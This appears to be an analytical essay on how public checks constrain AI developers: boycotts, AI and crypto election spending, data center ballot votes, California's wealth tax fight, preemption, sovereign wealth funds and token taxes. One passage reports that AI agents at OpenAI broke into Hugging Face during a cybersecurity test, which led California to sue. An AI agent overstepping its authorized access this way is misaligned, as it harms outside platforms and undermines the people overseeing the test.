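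Anthropic gained more from the boycott than OpenAI seems to have lost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Anthropic's refusal cost it a contract worth up to $200 million. But the refusal also brought it many new users. A developer may be more willing to refuse a powerful customer if it expects other customers to reward it.

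### When rivals make leaving effective

The users who left ChatGPT had an unusually good alternative in Claude, which could do most of the same things and took only a few minutes to switch to. Its developer, Anthropic, had also just taken the opposite position on the issue that angered them. Business customers often find it harder to switch because they have built a developer's models into their own software, but those that already buy from several developers can move work between them.

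Competition helps much less when people object to something that all the leading developers do. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving AI. A customer who agrees with him cannot punish one by switching to the other, and a researcher who moves to a competitor only helps a different company race. Both would have to leave the leading developers altogether, which would be a bigger sacrifice, or persuade a government to impose the same limits on every company.

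## Elections, ballot measures and state enforcement in the United States

A government can impose the same limits on every AI developer, which customers and staff cannot do. Whether American voters can get such limits depends partly on how much AI money sways elections, and the elections of November 3, 2026 gave conflicting evidence. Political committees funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent about $250 million and lost most of the competitive races they entered. Voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. But Californians rejected a tax on billionaires after its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one.

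### Separating AI money from crypto money

The committees were super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Crypto accounted for $170 million of the total, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI super PACs spent the other $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

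Crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that the groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that, about 86%, was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Democrat Sherrod Brown won. The total is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI spending.

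The AI industry also funded political networks that opposed each other. Leading the Future, the largest, wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigns.

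The table shows the AI money in the competitive general election races that White covered, including money that groups spent on the same candidates in primaries.

| Race | AI group's spending | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham, from super PACs linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
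| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, from Public First | Lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, from Leading the Future | Lost |
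| North Carolina District 1 | $612,000 against Buckhout, from the Guardrails Alliance | Won |
| Colorado District 8 | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, from Public First | Won |

These sums are small for federal elections. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

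The two networks had spent far more on primaries, $50.7 million. They spent the largest part of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI models, and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores came second in the Democratic primary in June.

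Neither network can claim much from that result. The side that spent more lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept one author of an AI law out of Congress but did not get an opponent of such laws elected instead.

Party also explains a lot of the November results. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans, and many of them might have lost even without AI money or arguments about AI.

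Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that AI mattered because 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favored AI. That is weak evidence unless we know how many Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If 80% of all House Republicans favored AI, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to favor it even if AI had no effect on who lost. South Carolina is better evidence because the winner, Annie Andrews, made her opponent's support for a data center a theme of the campaign and called her "Data Center Darline".

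### Why a win rate does not measure influence

Fairshake, the main crypto network, told an industry newsletter that its side won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. A group can raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who would win anyway.

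A legislator in a safe seat doesn't need a donor's help to win but may still be more willing to take the donor's call. The win rate includes such a gift as an election victory, but it is better described as an attempt to gain access.

A low win rate can also hide a lot of influence, because politicians may change their positions before the election. Suppose ten legislators plan to support a strict AI law, and a super PAC threatens to spend $5 million against each of them. Nine back down, so the super PAC spends only against the tenth, who wins. It has lost its only race but stopped nine of the ten legislators from supporting the law.

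Deterrence of this kind was one of the AI super PACs' aims. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them. The $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores could therefore have discouraged state legislators from writing AI bills, even though his opponent had similar views. Nobody has measured how many bills legislators decided not to write as a result.

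The November results probably made the threat less frightening. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future, which started with around $100 million, finished with just over $20 million. A threatened legislator can also turn to Public First for money. But a candidate who relies on a network backed by Anthropic may be reluctant to ask Anthropic hard questions, so competition between developers protects politicians better against a single company than against the whole industry.

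### Votes on data centers

Local voters had much more success against the industry. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in ten states that would restrict data center construction, and voters sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. In a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center where they lived.

Towns have bargaining power because developers need land, electricity and permits. That power is greatest before construction starts. A vote avoids the coordination problem that weakens a boycott, because a town's majority can stop a project for everyone. Voters also give up few permanent jobs by refusing a data center.

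The near-unanimous result overstates national opposition to data centers, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. The votes were mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. They could raise a developer's costs and slow its growth, although a company that loses in one town can look for another. They did not require developers to explain how they test their models or let anyone punish them for releasing a dangerous one.

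### The tax on billionaires

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. Many of the people it covered had made their money in technology, though it was not a tax on AI. A union of health workers proposed it to replace federal money for health care. According to *Proposition 40*, the California Secretary of State's entry in the official voter guide, 90% of the revenue would have gone to health care. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated in the same entry that the tax would probably have raised tens of billions of dollars over several years.

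Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%. Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat it and promote two rival measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million.

Spending on that scale can be a good investment. Someone with $100 billion would have owed about $5 billion, so contributing $100 million was worthwhile if it reduced the tax's chance of passing by more than two percentage points. If the tax had raised $50 billion, the benefit to California's 39 million residents would have averaged less than $1,300 each. Few people would give much to a campaign for that, especially since they would benefit whether or not they gave. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of difference in 1965 to explain why small groups with a lot at stake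 organize more easily than large ones.

The money plausibly decided the result. The tax would have passed if about 3% of voters had switched from no to yes, and advertising seems to work better on ballot measures than in contests between the parties. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. They found some persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters cannot rely on a party label. This would help explain why $64 million failed to defeat a well-known Democrat in Ohio while a larger campaign may have succeeded in California.

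There are other explanations. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, notes that Californians have often voted against taxes or for limits on them. Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association also opposed Proposition 40, so voters heard objections from people they might have trusted more than billionaires.

Support for California's proposed tax on billionaires' wealth varied more by age than by income. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), an Associated Press report, about half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported the tax, compared with about four in ten of those with higher incomes. Most voters under 30 supported it, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 or over opposed it.

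Opponents also argued that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income taxes. Brin and Larry Page began cutting ties with the state before the residency date. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years and reached an agreement with Meta to help him pay the tax without losing his stake. Some people linked the tax to Meta's plan to issue non-voting shares. Businesses can influence officials because governments need private investment, and in California the fear of losing it may have influenced voters directly.

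Estimates of how much revenue the state would lose vary widely. A critical study from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, counted six billionaires who publicly left before the residency date. Together they had $536 billion, nearly 30% of the wealth the tax would have covered. The study concluded that the state would lose more from departures than it gained from the tax. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

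At 5%, the six departures would have cost the state about $27 billion of the one-time tax, but the remaining 70% of the wealth could still have yielded about $60 billion if everyone else paid in full. Lost income tax of $1 billion a year would take decades to cancel that out, so the study's conclusion depends on much larger income tax losses than the state's analysts expected. Still, the departures are evidence that very rich people can escape a state tax before anyone votes on it.

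### What Proposition 42 does

Proposition 42 was one of the two rival measures. Voters approved it narrowly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 42* explains its main terms:

- The state cannot introduce new taxes on owning personal property, including businesses, intellectual property and financial assets such as shares.
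- The state has less freedom to introduce taxes that apply to something a person did, or was, before the tax took effect.
- Both limits cover taxes from January 1, 2026 onward, so they could have stopped Proposition 40 even if it had passed, provided Proposition 42 received more votes.

The measure still allows the state to tax AI wealth by raising taxes on income, including profits from selling shares. But a founder pays income tax on her gains only when she sells, while a tax on ownership could have applied to them immediately.

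The limit on retroactive taxes may matter as much. Proposition 40 used a residency date ten months before the election, so nobody could avoid the tax by moving once it seemed likely to pass. If a future tax applied only to people who lived in California after it took effect, residents would have time to move before then.

Proposition 42 amends the state constitution, so the legislature cannot repeal it alone. Voters could repeal it by approving another amendment with a simple majority. Supporters of Proposition 40 have said they may try again in 2028, but any new campaign would have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42 as well as approve a new proposal.

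Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that the campaign for Proposition 42 received $159 million, mainly from billionaires. Newsom endorsed the measure, and firefighters' and police unions helped promote it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. The advertisements warned about a tax that some future government might propose, but the measure's immediate use was to block Proposition 40, the tax on the ballot. Proposition 40 generally exempted pensions and retirement accounts.

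### Whose preferences policy follows

Elections are only one way money can influence policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at middle incomes and at the 90th percentile, recorded which side major interest groups took, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

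Middle-income Americans' preferences predicted policy when considered alone. When Gilens and Page put the preferences of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups in the same statistical model, the effect of middle-income preferences fell almost to zero, while the other two still had substantial effects. The government adopted about 18% of the proposals that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

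Critics who reanalyzed the data thought this overstated the power of the affluent. Omar Bashir (2015) noted that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Middle-income and affluent people also agree so often that it is hard to estimate their separate effects, and Bashir's simulations suggested that the method could miss real influence by middle-income people. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got what they wanted on 53% of those, and the middle-income group on 47%.

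Gilens and Page replied that counting wins treats a two-point disagreement the same as a forty-point one. They also argued that people who get what they want only because the affluent agree with them have little influence of their own. This is a fair point about power, since the agreement might not last. But the reanalyses make it hard to defend the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence.

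The study is also weak evidence of how much influence billionaires have. Its "affluent" were people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so their incomes were closer to those of senior engineers than of founders. The interest groups in the study are more comparable to AI developers. Many of the most influential ones represented business, and their positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted.

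In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got their way when voters paid little attention, because politicians and journalists relied on managers for expertise and had nothing to gain by opposing them. When an issue became prominent, politicians had a reason to respond to voters, and lobbying worked less well.

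The votes on data centers fit this pattern. Voters can easily see data centers and their own electricity bills, but rules on how a developer must test a model are much harder to follow. Culpepper's reasoning suggests that AI developers should do best on such technical questions, and their losses in prominent elections do not rule that out. The billionaire tax fits less well, because it was one of the most prominent issues in the state and the wealthy still won. They may have needed $378 million because quiet lobbying could not settle it.

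### How much California depends on technology

California is a test case for the idea that governments go easy on the companies that fund them. The state taxes stock pay, the shares employees receive as part of their wages, as ordinary income, and employers withhold the tax when employees receive the shares. In December 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* put withholding on technology companies' stock pay at more than $10 billion a year. CalMatters (2026) reported that this was about 10% of all income tax withholding in 2025.

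Withholding supplies about 70% of the state's income tax, according to another analysis by the Legislative Analyst's Office. Tax on stock pay at technology companies therefore provides about 7% of income tax revenue (0.10 × 0.70). Income tax makes up roughly two-thirds of the state's general fund, so tax on this stock pay provides a little under 5% of the fund, far below the roughly 30% that Norway gets from oil.

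The true dependence is larger, because these figures leave out employees' ordinary salaries and investors' gains from selling technology shares. California raised its earlier income tax forecast mainly because it expected $21.2 billion more from capital gains and $13.3 billion more from withholding. Winegarden (2026) reports in *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California’s Upcoming Budget* that the top 1% of taxpayers typically pay 40% to 50% of the state's income tax.

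A fall in share prices would quickly hurt California's budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) projects a $2 billion deficit for that year, but annual deficits of more than $30 billion if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble and the market crashed in 2027. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that they could reach $35 billion by 2028–29.

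Unlike an oil state, California still depends on people's work, because much of this money is tax on the pay of a small, wealthy group of employees. If AI replaced them, the state would lose that revenue unless it collected more from the companies' profits or from their owners. Proposition 42 has ruled out one way of doing that.

### The suit against OpenAI and California's AI laws

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

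If the state's lawsuit goes ahead, a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its executives testify, which journalists and outside testers cannot do. The court can also impose consequences if the state wins.

California's law protecting some AI whistleblowers also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a tiny sum for a leading developer, so the duty to disclose probably matters more than the fine.

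California did all of this despite depending more than most states on technology revenue. That is good evidence that such dependence doesn't necessarily make a government afraid to act, but it doesn't show that the dependence has no effect. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and his veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill covered models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so his reasons may not have been mainly economic.

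California's separate offices may explain part of the pattern. The elected attorney general enforces the law without having to balance the budget. Governor Newsom, who does have to balance it, opposed the wealth tax because he expected rich residents and their businesses to leave. OpenAI is also not one of the state's five largest technology companies, whose stock pay matters most to state revenue. A suit that threatened to halve Google's or Nvidia's share price would be a harder test of the state's willingness to enforce the law.

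### Whether federal law will override the states

State laws and lawsuits can restrain AI developers only as long as federal law allows them. Congress can preempt state law, either by replacing it with federal rules or by forbidding states to regulate. A federal minimum standard would still let California set stricter rules, but if Congress banned state rules and put nothing in their place, developers would answer to fewer public bodies.

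President Donald Trump's administration supports federal preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and he called for legislation to create a national standard.

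An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law. Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national rulebook in November 2026. From January, any such bill will need Democratic votes in both chambers, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump and the Democrats might agree to limit state laws in return for strong federal rules.

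Culpepper would expect business to do well on preemption, because a few lines in a long bill can decide it and most voters will never read them. But the 99 to 1 vote shows that senators may abandon the idea once it attracts attention. The wording of a preemption law would also determine whether cases like California's could continue. If the law preempted only rules written for AI, states might still be free to sue under their general laws on negligence and consumer protection, but a broader law could stop those suits.

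## Public funds, dividends and taxes on AI capital

Laws and lawsuits can restrain AI developers, but they do little to distribute what the developers earn. A government could do that by taxing AI companies or owning part of them. Norway and Alaska have turned oil income into investment funds for the public. Their experience helps show whether people who share in the returns also gain any control, and what happens to a government that comes to rely on the money.

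### Norway's oil fund

The Norwegian state collects most of the profit from the country's oil and gas. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns stakes in many fields directly, and holds two-thirds of the energy company Equinor. This income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. Parliament takes out enough to cover the gap between the government's spending and its other revenue. Under a rule from 2001, these withdrawals should not, over time, exceed the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government now estimates at 3% a year.

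Norway's oil fund held 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, or about 3.9 million kroner for each Norwegian. Three percent a year comes to about 660 billion kroner, which Norwegians receive as public services rather than checks.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund now earns much more from its investments than the country adds from oil. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* reports a 2025 return of 2,362 billion kroner, about seven times the 327 billion of new money added that year. About 72% of the fund was in company shares by mid-2026.

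The Ministry of Finance sets the overall investment strategy and the central bank manages the fund, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. The ministry answers to parliament, which debates the fund every year. But the central bank's managers decide how to vote the shares, and they publish their decisions five days before each company's meeting. The fund backed a call for more oversight at Alphabet without a prior vote by parliament or the public.

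The fund's votes also carry limited weight. It may not own more than 10% of any company's voting shares, and on average it owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies. Norwegians therefore have a small, indirect say in how these companies behave, even though they receive a large income from them.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not this principal. Since 1982, it has used some of the earnings to pay an equal dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025. That year's dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought about three times as much.

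Alaska's voters have defended the Permanent Fund dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising to restore full payments.

Keeping that promise would have meant large cuts elsewhere. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so the dividend competes with schools and other services for the fund's earnings. Those earnings now supply more than half of the state's general-purpose revenue. In 2019, Dunleavy vetoed about 40% of the University of Alaska's state funding, then accepted a smaller cut when opponents began a campaign to recall him. For 2025, he proposed a dividend of nearly $4,000.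 The legislature approved $1,000 and kept the rest for other purposes.

Cutting the dividend works like a tax that takes the same amount from everyone. If each person's dividend falls by $1,000, a family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income.

Alaska shows that a dividend can create a large group of voters who regard public money as their own and will defend it. There is less evidence that it makes them stricter with the industry that funds it. In 2020, Alaskans rejected higher taxes on the state's largest oil fields by 58% to 42%, after oil companies far outspent the measure's supporters. Many Alaskans also depend on the industry for jobs, so the dividend may have had little to do with the result.

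### A tax on tokens

Developers measure the use of their language models in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Position*, the March 2026 paper in favor of taxing AI use, proposes charging developers a percentage of what they bill for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. Only companies with revenue above some threshold would pay.

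The customer's country would collect the tax. Argentina, for example, could collect it on sales to Argentinians even if the model ran in a Texas data center. A tax on profits would bring Argentina much less, because an AI company can assign its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record its profits there.

The proposal relies on cloud companies, which run models for many developers, to check what the developers report. It has three stages:

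1. The cloud company tries to verify the number of tokens from the outside, without access to the model's internal workings.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway does something similar with oil, which it taxes at official prices so that companies cannot understate what they sold it for.
3. If that fails too, the developer must show auditors how the model generated its output.

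The first two methods do not work reliably yet, so for now the tax would need the third, which developers would resist because it could expose trade secrets. A business that ran a freely available model on its own computers could also avoid the tax, unless governments tracked who owned advanced chips.

Some of these measures may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, tax officials could check it against ordinary sales records, as they do with a sales tax. Counting tokens would matter more for flat-rate subscriptions, where the bill does not depend on use, and for free users, who have no bill and far outnumber ChatGPT's paying customers.

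A bigger weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumption, so it would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. Economists usually favor such exemptions because taxing what businesses buy from one another distorts how they produce things. But a company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on that use, even though *Position* presents such taxes as a way to stop the tax system from favoring machines over people. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If the exemption covered all those sales, a 10% tax would have collected about 2% of the company's revenue.

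Smaller countries might also struggle to keep the tax in place. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. *Position* suggests that a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone.

A token tax would give the public income but no votes. *Position* itself compares a state that relies on taxes on AI capital to an oil state that neglects its people. A tax on households' purchases would partly avoid this problem, because the government would collect less if households became too poor to buy AI services. But the government would also lose revenue whenever it restricted the use of these services, for example by limiting children's access to chatbots.

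### Wealth funds and broader ownership

AI developers have themselves suggested public wealth funds. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI companies among the policies that governments could study. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Sam Altman had published a more radical proposal in 2021, under which large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adults.

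None of these proposals would necessarily give citizens control. If a public fund bought 10% of Meta's shares from ordinary investors and let citizens decide how to vote them, Mark Zuckerberg would still have a majority of the votes. A public stake could change how the company behaves only if the law also limited founders' extra votes or gave the public's shares special rights.

Delilah Rothenberg, who runs the nonprofit Predistribution Initiative, makes a similar objection in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. She argues that basic income and centralized wealth funds leave concentrated power unchecked and most people dependent on modest payments from above. She would rather give shares and a role in governance to workers and the communities that host projects.

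Her most detailed proposal is for drivers who lose work to self-driving taxis. Cities would issue operating permits only to companies that paid a suggested 15% of their fares into a trust run by the drivers. The trust would divide its money among immediate payments to drivers, a capped stake in the taxi company, and accounts with more diversified investments.

This plan's bargaining power does not depend on anyone's labor, because the taxi company needs the city's streets. A town could similarly ask for shares before letting a developer build a data center. But drivers would control the trust but not the taxi company, and the cap on their stake would limit any votes they gained. They would also profit when self-driving taxis did well, which might make them reluctant to support safety rules that kept the taxis off the road.

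### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders agreed. Lichtenberg reports that the fund received 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares. They were worth about $70 billion at November's public offering price and about $100 billion in early December.

The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers affected by AI, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, the board can add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. The first rise could more than double the fund's value, from 5 (5% of 100) to 10.5 (7% of 150).

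These sums are enormous for a charity but small for a country. If the fund split 4% of $70 billion among all Americans each year, each person would receive about $8 a year. The same money could do much more for a small group, such as workers in one industry.

The public does not direct the fund's giving. Anthropic set the fund up as a company that it wholly owns, which gives the fund more freedom than a conventional charity to choose between donations and direct payments. A week after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) described the fund's recipients and governance as undecided. As sole owner, Anthropic can choose who runs the fund unless it gives that power to someone else. The fund has no power over Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's foundation can dismiss OpenAI's directors.

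Giving all the fund's shares to ordinary citizens would not change who controls Anthropic. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026), so the citizens could vote, but the founders' special share would still outvote them.

Groups that receive the money may also become less willing to criticize Anthropic. A nonprofit that hoped for a grant would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and its grant might shrink if a safety scandal hurt the share price. Grants would depend less on the company's goodwill if an independent board chose recipients for several years at a time, and less on its share price if the shares were gradually sold to buy other investments.

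### Governments as shareholders

The US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders in August 2025, when it acquired almost 10% of the chip maker for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants and a defense program that Congress had already funded, so President Trump did not need a new vote to use it to buy shares. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so taxpayers would receive income only if the company resumed payments or the government sold its shares.

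A government can also gain control over a company without receiving income from it. In June 2025, the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government received a "golden share". This share pays no dividend, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of the country. A similar share in an AI developer could let public officials delay a dangerous model. It would also give a president considerable power over the company, and voters could influence how that power was used only by replacing the president.

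Some Gulf governments already own AI capital without answering to an electorate. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Voters cannot remove the ruler in either country, and in 2024 Qatar ended elections to its legislative council. Citizens may benefit when their governments spend the returns, but they cannot compel that spending or decide how the state uses its influence over a developer.

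Investors may have more influence than their small stakes suggest. In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei accepted that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators. He argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to remain a leading developer without the region's money. He also recognized that investors could gain soft power over the company because it hoped they would invest more later.

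The table compares these arrangements. "Votes" means votes at the companies that earn the money, not in elections.

| Arrangement | Income for the public | Votes for the public | Government dependence on AI profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Yes, through public services | Indirect and small | Moderate, through share prices |
| Alaska's fund | Yes, through dividends and services | None directly | Some, through share prices |
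| Token tax | Yes, if the government spends it on the public | None | Depends on AI sales rather than profits |
| National AI wealth fund | Yes | Only if its rules provide them | High, unless it diversifies |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | For recipients it chooses | None | None |
| US stake in Intel | Only from dividends or a sale | Mostly committed to the board | Slight |
| Gulf states' stakes | At the government's discretion | None | Low while oil and other investments dominate |

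### When the regulator needs the profits

A government that depends on AI income may hesitate to regulate the companies that provide it. The United States had this problem with offshore oil. Until 2010, one federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected royalties from offshore drilling and enforced safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, a presidential commission found that raising revenue had come to dominate the agency's work. It also found that regulators lacked money and expertise, so the conflict of interest was only part of the problem. The government split the agency to separate revenue collection from safety enforcement.

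Splitting an agency separates its inspectors from the revenue, but the politicians who write the budget still need that money. The Trump administration has even sought revenue from exports that the government restricts for security reasons, so the government would collect more if it approved more sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip there in return for 25%.

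Spreading public money across many companies can weaken this conflict. Suppose a safety rule would reduce a developer's annual profit by $10 billion but save other companies $12 billion in damage from cyberattacks. The government taxes profits at 25%. It can own 20% of the developer, or it can own 1.5% of every company. In billions of dollars, the rule would change its income like this:

| | Owns 20% of the developer | Owns 1.5% of every company |
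|---|---|---|
| Tax from the developer | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Share of the developer's after-tax profit | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Tax from other companies | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Share of other companies' after-tax profit | 0 | +0.1 |
| Total | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The first government loses money by protecting the public, while the second gains. A diversified owner also has less to fear from one developer's threat to leave the country. But it would still lose money from a rule that mostly benefited people rather than companies, such as one protecting children who use chatbots.

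A broad fund cannot avoid AI altogether, because it invests more money in companies with higher market values, and many of the most valuable companies now sell AI or AI chips. If a crash in AI stocks pulled all share prices down 30%, Norway's fund would lose about 4,900 billion kroner. Under the 3% rule, the government could spend about 150 billion kroner less each year.

Norway has changed how its sovereign wealth fund handles ethical objections, partly to protect the fund's returns. An independent Ethics Council used to recommend which companies the fund should exclude, and published its advice. In 2025, the central bank sold the fund's shares in Caterpillar, whose machines the Israeli military had used. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the same reasoning could force the fund to sell a large American technology company.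 The government suspended the council's role and asked a committee to review the rules.

In October 2026, the committee proposed that the council stop recommending exclusions and keep its advice to the central bank private. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), the proposal would also let financial considerations override ethical ones. Norwegians would then know less about what the companies they own had done, and the fund would be freer to keep its shares in them.

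This is good evidence that even a very diversified owner can become reluctant to sell the largest technology companies. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because selling shares is different from making safety rules and Norway is not the main regulator of American companies. The US State Department had also objected to the Caterpillar decision, so Stoltenberg may have worried about relations with Washington as well as returns.

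Norwegian voters can still influence the outcome. The government has to consult on the proposals before it makes its own, and it needs support from the Socialist Left and the Greens to pass its budget. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that both parties attacked the committee's plan to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons. An Emirati who objected to one of MGX's investments would have no comparable party to vote for.
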